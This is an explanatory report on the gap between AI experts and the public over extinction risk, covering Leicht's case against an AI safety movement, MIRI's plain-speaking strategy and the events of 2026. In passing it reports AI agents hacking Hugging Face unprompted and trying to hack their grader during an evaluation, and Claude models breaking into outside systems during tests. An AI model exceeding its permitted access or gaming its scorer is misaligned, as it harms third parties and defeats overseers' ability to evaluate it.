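# The epistemic gap between AI experts and the public over existential risk

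## What the gap is and who stands on each side

The epistemic gap between AI experts and the public is the difference between what a small group of specialists know and believe about the dangers of AI and what everyone else does. People argue about the gap most when the danger is human extinction, because some specialists hesitate to raise that subject with people who lack their background. The phrase comes from Anton Leicht, who comments on the politics of AI. He used it in spring 2026 in an interview for Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article on whether the people who work on AI risk need ordinary people ("normies") on their side.

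Leicht described a "huge epistemic gap" between a small group "who think they're on the inside" and everyone else. He says they "think" so, without granting that they are. He added that he had no solution and that "people are just not that good at it", which could mean that the public is bad at following the subject or that insiders are bad at explaining it. The reporter writes that Leicht, like many others in the field, is wary of talking to a general audience about existential risk unless he can be confident that non-experts know enough to contribute productively. This more contentious claim is a paraphrase in which only the phrase "lowest common denominator" is quoted. That phrase, the rudest, is therefore Leicht's, but his reasoning about background knowledge may have been milder or more qualified than the reporter's version.

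The reporter was writing after two events in San Francisco. In March, a protest outside the office of Anthropic, a leading AI company, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. On 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, and police arrested a twenty-year-old who had written online about existential risk. In the article, Leicht opposes building a popular movement because he expects that one taking up everybody's grievances would end up dropping the issue of extinction.

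An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This includes a future in which people survive but never again decide anything important. Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The worry linking these terms is that a company will build a superintelligence whose aims turn out to differ from what its makers wanted, and that by then nobody will be able to switch it off.

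A small-scale example occurred in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), stresses that nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, and that they also tried to hack the "grader", the software that scored their performance. He concedes that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he fears that within six to twelve months, agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. The forecast is one executive's judgement, but the incident gives laypeople a concrete case to picture.

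### Who counts as an expert

"AI experts" do quite different kinds of work. Some are machine-learning researchers, who build and study the systems. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and Jacob Coxon, who spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. These researchers know how a model comes to do what it does, but their work doesn't teach them how a legislature or an army would respond to it.

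Specialists in AI safety study how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to notice when they don't. One of them is Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on this problem, known as "alignment". According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many researchers in the field feel they have to work inside a company to study the newest models, and those who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to spend time writing papers. As a result, outsiders have less research to check. The field also selects for people who already take the danger seriously. The interviewer behind *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of conversations with safety specialists about strategy, admitted that everyone approached already accepted to some degree that AI is an existential risk. The number of worried safety specialists is therefore weak evidence that the worry is correct.

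Leicht is a policy professional whose knowledge is of governments and voters. In the ChinaTalk interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, his subjects include the backlash against data centres and why a pause in AI development would fail where a coordinated slowdown might succeed. When someone like him doubts that non-experts have the background to contribute, it is fair to ask which background he means, because someone may be an expert in machine learning or in politics without knowing much about the other.

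The label causes confusion in the news. In September 2026 Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. That same week, *America's great AI freakout has begun*, in the Hindustan Times, described the extinction view as a fringe opinion among industry experts. Both can be right, because Coxon was writing about what AI *could* do and about people he had worked with, while the article referred to the view that AI *will* cause extinction and to a wider set of experts.

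Some experts in neighbouring fields do not side with Coxon, which complicates the division between experts and the public. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) reports that security experts take the incidents of 2026 as a reason for tighter oversight, not panic. According to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told WIRED that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence; she worries more about the use of AI in operating nuclear facilities. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the RAND Corporation, worries about engineered pathogens.

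In this report, a layperson is someone with no training or work in AI or AI policy, whatever their other expertise. A heart surgeon counts as a layperson, and so do most senators. "Insiders" are the small community of researchers, policy staff, funders and writers who work on existential risk from AI. Some laypeople become insiders. John Sherman made television and video in Baltimore for decades and, as he told Transformer, "didn't know anything about AI" until he came across a 2023 TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for many years. Sherman now heads an advocacy group, the AI Risk Network.

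### What the gap could consist of

Insiders may think extinction more likely than the public does, which is what most people would assume the gap to be. This difference is less certain than it looks, since *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) already cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future.

Leicht's worry, as the reporter paraphrases it, is instead about knowledge. Two people can give a pollster the same answer when only one of them could explain how the disaster would happen. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) describes this difference from inside the industry. People there, he writes, were watching a trend and strongly suspected that within a few years AI would reshape politics as nuclear weapons had, while people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something closer to a consumer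 app or a cryptocurrency. Gabriel Alfour, who started a campaign to brief politicians on extinction risk, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most laypeople and policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the extinction risk, and that most AI policy organisations wrongly act as if the difficulty were persuasion. Both men have positions to defend, since Amodei is explaining why his company asked for so little regulation for so long and Alfour is explaining why his campaign was needed.

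Meanwhile, the debate among insiders keeps moving to new questions. In early December 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #197*, an issue of his newsletter, that his next topic would be what people should do if they ever got an aligned superintelligence, one whose aims match those its makers intended. He mentioned in passing that many people had declared themselves against "handoverism", which is giving the future over to AI. Someone who first heard the word "superintelligence" that September would have a lot to learn before joining that argument.

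Trust also divides insiders from the public. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and "express fear privately". Insiders can weigh these private remarks because they hear them and know the speakers, while a layperson gets the public version from companies with something to sell. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why Amodei should set the rules, even if his concern is genuine, when his company is winning the race he deplores and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf has been analyzing technology executives' manifestos for years, so his distrust does not come from ignorance, and explaining how models work would not remove it.

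This is why it helps to distinguish the kinds of gap. Someone who disagrees needs an argument and someone who is uninformed needs an explanation, but neither is much use to a listener who suspects the speaker's motives. In practice these gaps overlap. Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, sent her friends a clip of Coxon on CNN. In the Hindustan Times article, she said that a few agreed with her, while others "don't necessarily get it or believe it". Not understanding a warning and not believing it are different problems, and when people don't reply, it is hard to tell which one they have.

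### How the subject reached the public

For years, extinction from AI was discussed mostly on blogs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to general readers in 2014 with *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. According to Transformer, the book also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, which builds the technology Bostrom warned about. Insiders who prefer discretion about the risk can point to that example.

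On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other ..." such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but the leaders of Meta did not. The Center described the signatories as a coalition of AI experts, philosophers, economists, climate scientists and others, and they included a former president of Estonia.

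The organisers wanted the public to hear this. In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, they wrote that people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that they hoped to "open up discussion". *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics* says they also hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. Yet the 22-word statement doesn't explain how AI could kill anyone. Its list of impressive names gave readers a reason to trust the claim but didn't teach them what the experts know.

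In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, made the argument in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares toured with the book, and in February 2026 he and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders. Wider interest was slow to follow. Daniel Roher, whose documentary about the risks of AI came out in March 2026, told the reporters of the Hindustan Times article that he had expected the film to have more impact.

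That summer, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that three versions of its Claude model had broken into the systems of three organisations after a configuration error gave them internet access during tests. In August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that its next model, Astra, would reach the "Critical" danger threshold in the company's safety rules. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) lists these events as the background to what Coxon did next.

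On 8 September Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused both of his former employers of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. One post in Coxon's thread drew 24.1 million views, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Other employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then issued their own warnings. Four days after the resignation Amodei published his call to slow AI development. Sanders appeared at a conference with Steve Bannon, a right-wing Trump supporter, which The Irish Times' *‘A lot of ’em can’t even spell AI’* (2026) counted among that week's "strange alliances". *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026)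 treated this period as a turning point for the industry.

The subject also came up in places where nobody had been discussing it. Two parents stopped Representative Josh Gottheimer at his daughter's field hockey match to ask "What is going on?", and a pastor in Miami took questions about AI at Bible study. In the Hindustan Times article, Soares said the message "never broke containment until now", which implies that neither the 2023 statement nor his book had brought it to a wider public.

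On 26 November Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, published an open letter to his family. It put the chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity before the end of 2030 at about a coin toss without a substantial slowdown (Faisal, 2026, *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*). Four days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI, but still rejected a pause. Representative Greg Casar responded that laws are better than blog posts and again called for the ban that he and Sanders have proposed (Common Dreams, 2026, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

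Leicht gave his interview months before any of this. Insiders can no longer decide whether the public hears about extinction, if they ever could. The open questions are how to talk about it and what to expect of the people listening.

Leicht and others who share his wariness would leave the serious discussion to people with the relevant background. Alfour and Soares would tell everyone plainly about the danger. So would Akshyae Singh, who trains online video-makers to cover AI safety and told Transformer that he can explain the danger to his parents. Sherman, like Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, would start with what already troubles people, such as jobs, children and data centres, and move from there to the risk of extinction. They disagree about whether experts and the public believe different things at all, and whether anyone can explain the argument quickly. They also disagree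 about how much a layperson must know to contribute, which experts a layperson has reason to believe, and the downsides of open and closed discussion.

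## The case for keeping the discussion among people with the background

Leicht made his fullest case against taking AI risk to a mass audience in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, months before the interview about the epistemic gap. He was responding to signs that insiders meant to organise the public. Yudkowsky and Soares were two weeks from publishing their book. The campaign group PauseAI had made national headlines in Britain with an attack on Google DeepMind, and MATS, a programme that prepares people for careers in AI safety, had begun steering some participants into movement-building. Leicht thought the effort was well funded, likely to gain traction and likely to do more harm than good. Little of his argument concerns what ordinary people can understand.

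Sherman, who had come to AI safety from television, read the essay as an attempt to shut people like him out. "How dare you?" he asked in a comment, adding that a small group in San Francisco had no business deciding who gets to talk about the greatest danger to people's families. Leicht replied that he had never argued that people who want to engage should stay away, and that democratic engagement is clearly important. He opposes insiders "building and incubating" that engagement as a strategy. He wrote that nobody needs to build a movement if the public is as ready to act as Sherman believes, and that probably nobody should build one if it takes coordination and incubation to produce.

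So Leicht would leave the public free to talk about extinction and would have insiders stop organising the talk.

### Why he expects a movement to fail

Nobody yet knows which laws would make advanced AI safe, so useful proposals have to change as the technology does. Leicht imagines a movement that had formed around limiting training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, to 10^25 (ten trillion trillion). This limit doesn't count the computing a model does later, while answering, which now contributes much of what the best systems can do. An American limit also doesn't bind Chinese companies, whose models have become more competitive. Leicht thinks a movement committed to this limit, or to a pause at the level of GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model of 2023), would be stuck with an unworkable demand today.

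A popular movement, he argues, can't drop such a demand quickly, as a small group of specialists can, because its members joined to win it and measure success by it, so changing it feels like betrayal and starts a fight. He points to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different grievances behind one policy. He thinks nobody could have moved them to another, and UKIP, the party most closely identified with the cause, did poorly in the years after the referendum.

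One commenter objected that Brexit shows movements can change their demands. Less than a decade later, the same coalition had reassembled around migration and "control" under the same leader, Nigel Farage, with the new complaint that elites had thwarted Brexit. A movement to pause AI could likewise keep enlarging its goals and blame each failure on AI elites. The objection is good, but as the commenter conceded, it is much less help to anyone who wants good policy from a movement, because the coalition's new demands followed its members' grievances. A limit on training compute has to change when the technology changes, even if the movement's members have no new grievance.

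Some useful requests have also stayed the same for years. In 2025 Leicht named transparency rules and whistleblower protections as modest measures that AI safety groups were already pursuing, and *Press Play To Continue* (Leicht, 2026), published the following March, offers a plan that begins with both. He complains that they are too small to rally a crowd, which is probably true. If so, much of the trouble is that good AI policy is dull. PauseAI's American branch avoids this problem by keeping to one large demand. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that people may join for any reason provided they agree with the group's solution. The demand for a pause doesn't go out of date as a number does, although the law would still have to include the number.

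Leicht also thinks a movement couldn't tell whether it was winning. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because a falling death count showed that they were still on course. There is no similar count for the risk of extinction, and some apparent victories might even increase that risk. If strict rules lead companies to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally, the public sees fewer dangerous products. But, as he told ChinaTalk in about August 2026, the frightening scenarios are those in which someone steals an internal model or the company loses control of it, as OpenAI did in the attack on Hugging Face.

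Cathy Rogers, a research consultant at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, draws a similar lesson from climate campaigning. She told Transformer that the movement's many quarrelling groups hold together because they all want to slow and reverse global warming, and she wondered whether the groups worried about AI could ever agree on a single goal. But specialists who draft careful policy in private have no better way than a crowd to check whether extinction has become less likely. The lack of a measure is therefore as good a reason for modesty among insiders as for keeping the public at a distance.

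Related causes can easily take over a movement that has no measure or lasting demand. Most people who want AI regulated have reasons other than extinction, such as their jobs, the environment or a dislike of technology companies, and a movement has to recruit them on those grounds. When its leaders can't say what to do next about extinction, Leicht expects members to turn to causes where the next step is obvious, and he expects the 2028 elections to encourage this shift. A senator who then hears only that voters "want AI regulation" can satisfy them with almost any AI bill and gains nothing by choosing the one that would reduce the risk.

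Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety in 2021, shares this fear. He told Transformer that passionate people with a bad understanding of the situation would overwhelm any alliance between AI safety and the broader opposition to AI, citing the dispute over data centres' water use as an example. McCoy, of Humans First, thinks the fear leads to the wrong conclusion. He told Transformer that Leicht's attitude was typical of the "anti-politics" of AI safety, and that Congress would deal with AI one way or another, so whichever organised groups turned up would shape the result. If he is right, people with other priorities will write the law whether or not those worried about extinction join them, and staying away to keep the message pure would leave it out of the bill.

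Leicht also worries about how popular support looks to politicians. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht credits popular opposition, voiced by Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and says it worked because lawmakers believed it was genuine. In his account, lawmakers cared about 5,000 committed activists as a sign of a much larger public mood, not for their votes, and would have stopped seeing them that way after learning that somebody had recruited and placed them. Political campaigners call manufactured grassroots support "astroturf", and Leicht fears that once some opponents of AI are believed to be astroturf, officials will use the charge to dismiss all of them, including those nobody organised.

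The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to communicate about AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money", Transformer reported. Yet organisation alone evidently doesn't discredit a cause, since Bannon is a professional political organiser and the senators believed him. Leicht concedes in a footnote that PauseAI also campaigned against the moratorium, but says its part was too small beside Bannon's for anyone to exploit. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the example of the British campaign against the slave trade, in which, according to Transformer, a small number of people lobbied lawmakers and built popular support at the same time. They founded their committee in 1787 and won the ban in 1807. This makes Leicht's distinction between spontaneous and incubated movements look too sharp, though politicians may still ask who funds a campaign.

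Leicht also worries about the experts' reputation. Research on the "radical flank effect", the help or harm that a movement's radicals do to its moderates, suggests that radicals can be useful when people see the two groups as separate. Leicht doubts that anyone would see protesters and policy groups as separate if they had the same donors. Sherman's career offers some support for this worry. The Center for AI Safety hired him as director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman told Transformer that he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want AI shut down.

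Leicht recommends narrow groups that speak for a particular set of people, rather than a movement. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Similar groups could speak for workers, or for artists concerned about copyright. Neighbouring causes can't easily capture a group that already belongs to one of them, and its mistakes won't rebound on safety researchers if nobody thinks of it as a safety group. But if safety donors funded a group that didn't present itself as a safety group, it would be more open to the charge of astroturfing than an honest campaign against extinction.

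### Older reasons for staying quiet

People working on AI safety were wary of publicity long before there was a movement. *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the replies Freitas-Groff received in 2017 when he asked whether their work should include public outreach. Most people in the field thought that only research was useful and that even outreach to elites should wait. They argued that nobody knew how to program a safe AI, so there was nothing to ask a government for. They also argued that regulation might restrict ethical developers and leave AI development to less ethical ones, and that the danger was so distant that working on it was like working on climate change in 1900.

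Freitas-Groff found this argument strong but still had reservations. He thought governments could already have encouraged the main developers to coordinate, and that careful, friendly outreach need not polarise anyone. Much of the 2017 case is now out of date because there are specific policies to ask for. Amodei has asked for a speed limit, and Sanders and Casar for a ban. The writer Erik Hoel rejected the reasoning even for the early years. In a 2023 post quoted by Transformer, he wrote that nobody had a foolproof plan for climate change in 1970 either, and that activism was the right response.

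Hoel's comparison depends on campaigners knowing what to push for. In 2022 someone asked on LessWrong, an online forum where many insiders write, why public awareness of AI risk wasn't an obvious priority. The person who gave the most developed answer argued that nobody knew what to push for. Safety, in this view, requires hitting a small target that researchers don't yet understand, and public pressure is too imprecise to hit it except by luck. Even people who only want to slow AI development still have to answer "slow what down, where, how?" Public awareness also can't be undone, so a campaign that went badly would hurt the chances of a better one later.

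The same writer explained why extra money and interest might not help much. Suppose twenty people know enough to choose which research to fund, and they receive 200 applications, 20 of them promising. Publicity then raises the total to 2,000 applications, 40 of them promising. The number of promising applications has doubled, but their share has fallen from 10 percent to 2 percent, and the same twenty people may find fewer of them. Training more reviewers would solve the problem, though slowly.

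Another person in the thread observed that the Obama administration had cut mercury pollution, mostly out of public view, but had achieved little on carbon dioxide, which was publicly controversial. A second replied that this gets the cause backwards, and that carbon dioxide became controversial because nobody can regulate it without hurting a great many businesses and people. If that is right, keeping quiet about AI would not make it as easy to regulate as mercury, since slowing AI would also cost powerful companies a lot of money. A third, who worked on telling the public about existential risk, doubted that campaigns could do much permanent damage. Famous people had been warning about AI for years in books, talks and newspapers and had hardly changed public opinion, so a clumsy first article was unlikely to ruin anything.

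Some insiders also feared panic, with markets crashing and people ignoring the law because they believed the end was near. Reporters described people reacting to Coxon's resignation mostly with questions and disbelief.

The most serious of the older fears is that warning people about superintelligence will also encourage them to build it. Some listeners will accept that the technology is coming and will matter enormously, reject the part about danger, and start building it. Governments may conclude that they must build it before their rivals do. According to Transformer, a founding belief of the field was that insiders should work as quietly as possible, because public or political attention might set off a race. As evidence that this worry wasn't paranoid, the article cites OpenAI, whose founding was "partially motivated" by Bostrom's book.

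That is a reporter's judgement, and "partially" leaves open whether OpenAI would have existed without the book. Even if it is true, it is an odd argument for confining the discussion to people with the background. Keeping the book away from schoolteachers and pastors would have made no difference, because OpenAI's founders were technology executives and AI researchers, the kind of people a discreet campaign would have approached first.

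The LessWrong answer gave a similar example, John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*. The writer said that recruiting him to work on safety might have seemed a good idea, but that he could have become interested enough to found a company to build general AI, which he did. Another participant then found an interview in which Carmack traced his interest to Altman's attempt to hire him for OpenAI, so he was drawn in by a recruiter rather than a warning. Publicity can add little to the race now, whatever it did in 2014. The person who asked the question pointed out in 2022 that the profit motive was already pushing people to build AI, and that motive has grown a great deal since.

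### What changed in 2026

The pause had reached Congress by late March 2026, when Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a moratorium on building data centres, which would have stopped the growth in computing that advanced AI depends on. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argued that even people who care only about catastrophe should oppose it, because a pause confined to the United States would send chips, money and engineers to other countries, where the work would resume beyond the reach of American voters. Preventing this would require an enforceable international treaty. A treaty takes years, but a domestic moratorium could pass before an election, so politicians and campaigners who dislike AI for other reasons would settle for the moratorium.

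Leicht expects the details to go wrong for the same reason. Jobs and the environment have larger lobbies than extinction does, so safety advocates would lose in any trade-off. They might get restrictions on releasing AI products, for example, but none on what companies build and use internally. Leicht thinks a partial pause would be worse than none, even though partial success is still progress in most areas of policy.

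A rebuttal on LessWrong, *contra leicht on ai pauses*, objects that Leicht's scenario requires advocates to have an oddly exact amount of power, enough to make a pause popular but too little to influence how it is written. The critic argues that opposition to AI is forming anyway, and that people worried about extinction should join it and steer it. Another reader noted that the Sanders bill already contained a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without laws against AI's dangers, including existential risk. Leicht had dismissed those export controls as inadequate because supply chains move, but their presence in the bill suggests that the advocates had some power.

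In his reply, Leicht agreed that the movement will come either way. He no longer hopes to prevent it, but he opposes attaching the fear of extinction to it. Advocates could easily be strong enough to help popularise a movement, he wrote, without being strong enough to make it accept something as demanding as an international treaty. That is plausible, since people take up a slogan far more readily than a verification regime. However, it does not answer the critic's deeper complaint. Leicht's alternative is transparency, then independent audits of AI companies, then precise rules to fix whatever the audits find, and the critic asks what happens if an audit finds that only a global pause will do.

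In April, Leicht (2026) extended his argument from movements to public attention in general. *Seductive Salience* claims that once an AI issue becomes salient, meaning that it weighs heavily in people's attention and votes, a policy's merits no longer decide whether it succeeds. He expects voters to blame AI for unemployment whatever the cause, and the success of the Sanders bill to depend on what Americans think of democratic socialism. He grants that attention is useful for blocking policies, as in the fight over the moratorium on state laws, and indispensable for large changes such as redistributing income. But he thinks international treaties and rules for the most advanced AI need precision, and he wants to keep them out of public attention for as long as possible.

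He suggests that AI companies and advocates of regulation, who both spend money on politics, coordinate some of that spending to persuade politicians to talk about something else. He admits that this would "delay a certain amount of public say" and writes that the democratic objection keeps him up at night. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term and let the public judge the result. He would give them at least until the run-up to the next presidential election.

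This goes much further than his position in 2025, when he told Sherman only that he objected to insiders stirring up public engagement. Now he wants them to hold it back, provided the AI companies are willing to compromise. If the companies appear to oppose all regulation, he considers it rational for advocates to appeal to the public, and he warns the companies that they will get worse laws as a result. He also acknowledges that someone who thinks the odds of doom are unbearably high will accept any progress, however unreliable. Much of his disagreement with the critic is therefore about how likely extinction is.

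He had softened a little on the pace of AI by the time of the ChinaTalk interview. He still rejected an indefinite pause, because he thought no government would knowingly crash the stock market, but said there could be a "good version" of a modest, coordinated slowdown. He doubted that catastrophic risk would become a major political issue, because the events most likely to frighten people into action would themselves be catastrophes. Within about a month, Coxon's resignation brought a surge of public interest. It is unclear whether that interest will last or decide anyone's vote.

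Leicht's account of American policy in the interview also counts against his position. He said that good safety policy needed only awareness among senior officials, and that this was arriving, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, taking an interest. But he also said the resulting policy was "dramatically over-indexed on cyber". An AI model called Mythos had proved very good at breaking into computers, alarmed banks had called the Treasury, and officials had built a system around giving defenders early access to new models. Early access works for software, which defenders can repair in time, but it would do little against a model that could design new diseases, because nobody can stockpile vaccines for all of them. No movement had pushed for this policy. A small number of officials had made it largely out of public view, and they were as easily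 swayed by the latest scare as Leicht expects a crowd to be.

### Which premises need an ignorant public

The doubt that the Transformer reporter attributed to Leicht, about whether non-experts have enough background knowledge, matters less in his essays than one would expect, because the other objections would remain even if every voter had read Bostrom and could explain how people might lose control of an AI system. Many voters would still care more about keeping their jobs, and senators would still want to know who had paid for the buses to the protest. Nobody could show with a number that the risk had fallen, and awareness would be just as hard to reverse. Knowledge would not stop a race either, since the people who start AI companies tend to know a good deal about AI already.

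An informed membership could change its demands more easily. People who understood why someone had proposed a limit of 10^25 operations could also understand why it had stopped working, and might not see its withdrawal as a betrayal. Getting thousands of them to agree on a replacement would still be slow. Their understanding would also make public pressure more precise, though no more precise than the experts' own knowledge of what to ask for.

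Two of Leicht's arguments rely on the public's ignorance. He predicts that voters will blame AI for every rise in unemployment, assuming that they can't tell what AI has caused, and sometimes even economists can't. He also expects protesters to damage researchers' reputation because, as he says, only a small expert audience knows the case for AI safety in any detail, so the protests will be the first that many people hear of it. That is a reason to explain the case to more people before the next protest.

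In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht says that some moderate safety proposals lend themselves to "honest conversation with intelligent voters". Rogers goes further, telling Transformer that many technical and policy people underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects, and that some are "very rude and dismissive" about involving it. She finds the fear of polarisation more reasonable, though in the experiments in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, politicising AI reduced both support for extreme petitions and people's willingness to mobilise. If Rogers is right about the public, Leicht's arguments about volatility and guilt by association are much weaker, but those about donors and rival causes are unaffected.

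## The case for telling everyone plainly

Sherman disagreed with Leicht about who gets to talk about extinction. He also objects to the lack of consent, and that objection would stand even if the public had nothing useful to add. He told Transformer that AI companies are reshaping society without asking anyone, by building systems they don't understand or know how to control and "that the experts say can kill everybody".

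People who want to tell everyone plainly about the danger make two independent arguments. The moral one is that people whose lives are at stake are entitled to hear what worried experts believe. The practical one is that politicians act when voters care, and that a softened warning makes the speaker sound unconvinced.

### What people are entitled to hear

Leicht's doubt about background knowledge does little to weaken the moral argument. A surgeon tells a patient the odds of dying during an operation, even though the patient couldn't perform it or judge the technique. By the same reasoning, the pastor in Miami should hear the insiders' honest estimate whether or not he could improve an AI bill. The comparison is imperfect because a patient can refuse the operation, but no individual can refuse superintelligence. The pastor can only vote, campaign or live differently. Sherman thinks campaigners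 should focus more on persuading people "that they can make a difference" than on persuading them that superintelligence is bad.

In 2023 Alfour and Connor Leahy, then head of the AI company Conjecture, published "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy", a personal essay aimed at insiders who say less in public than they believe. Some readers replied that leaving something out isn't lying. One argued that the courtroom oath would not need to include "the whole truth" if omissions were already lies. The follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, treats this as the worst of the objections, but it is stronger than that. A policy analyst who proposes a transparency law without mentioning extinction has said nothing false, though she does lie if a senator asks whether the law would deal with her worst fear and she says yes. Most of the disputed cases fall somewhere between these two, as when she notices that the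 senator has misunderstood and doesn't correct him.

The oath also supports the other side, though. Courts demand the whole truth because a jury has to decide something important and has no other way to learn what the witness knows. Voters are in much the same position if, as Coxon claims, senior people at AI companies express their fear only in private.

The public can hear what experts believe "in their own terms" only if the experts avoid jargon. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic who now runs the non-profit Palisade Research, practised explaining the risk to strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. He says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that words like "mesa-optimizers" mean nothing to them, but when he says "I think we might all die", they want to hear more. Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment researcher,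 wrote just as plainly in a post quoted in Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* that people at the company really do believe AI could kill all humans, and that he put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. A layperson can understand that statement and see that the figure is one man's estimate.

If people are entitled to hear the worried experts' view, they are also entitled to know how many experts reject it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, most AI experts in universities and industry say there is no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole human species. A campaigner who leaves this out makes the kind of omission Alfour and Leahy complained about.

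### MIRI's turn to the public

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its history on research and regarded persuading the general public as a distraction. It changed course in 2023, the year Yudkowsky gave a TED talk and wrote an article in TIME calling for a complete shutdown of advanced AI development. In 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

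MIRI explained the change in its 2024 communications strategy. It wants the major powers to halt the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, but it expects ordinary politics to weaken any such bill into an ineffective compromise. It thinks only politicians who really understand that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children", would pass strong enough laws and enforce them. In the meantime, it asks governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the rules and controls they would need to stop dangerous development if they decided to.

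MIRI shares some of Leicht's worry about background knowledge. It concedes in its strategy that some policymakers can't verify its claims or even reason deeply about them. It therefore wants to reach the advisers whom politicians consult, especially those with national security experience. It also wants to reach the general public, because elected politicians want to please their constituents, and to keep arguing with technical specialists, since only they can hold its claims to a high standard.

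People had advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic and preserve the organisation's credibility. The manager declined, partly because other groups were already doing that, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private while saying something weaker in public. MIRI also argues in its strategy that audiences know when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message will motivate a measure as drastic as a worldwide halt. This last point is hard to dispute, because a voter who has heard only about biased hiring software has no reason to support a halt. But it applies mainly to advocates who want a halt. Someone who wants independent audits of AI companies can argue for them by citing hacking or fraud.

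MIRI has found it difficult to speak plainly. In a review of its communications work in 2024, it reported "many false starts" in writing for readers less technical than its usual audience.

Soares, MIRI's president, took the practical argument further in 2025 in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He believes listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who seems ashamed of fearing extinction teaches the audience that the fear is shameful. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. In reply, the official expressed more worry about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

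Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction and to include serious penalties. Legislators weakened the bill, then passed it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of his who helped write it concluded that it was slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had been weakened a little more. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noticed that Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies, as though AI were like any other young industry. He argues that it looks "fishy" to a politician when people who supposedly expect everyone to die ask for annual reports.

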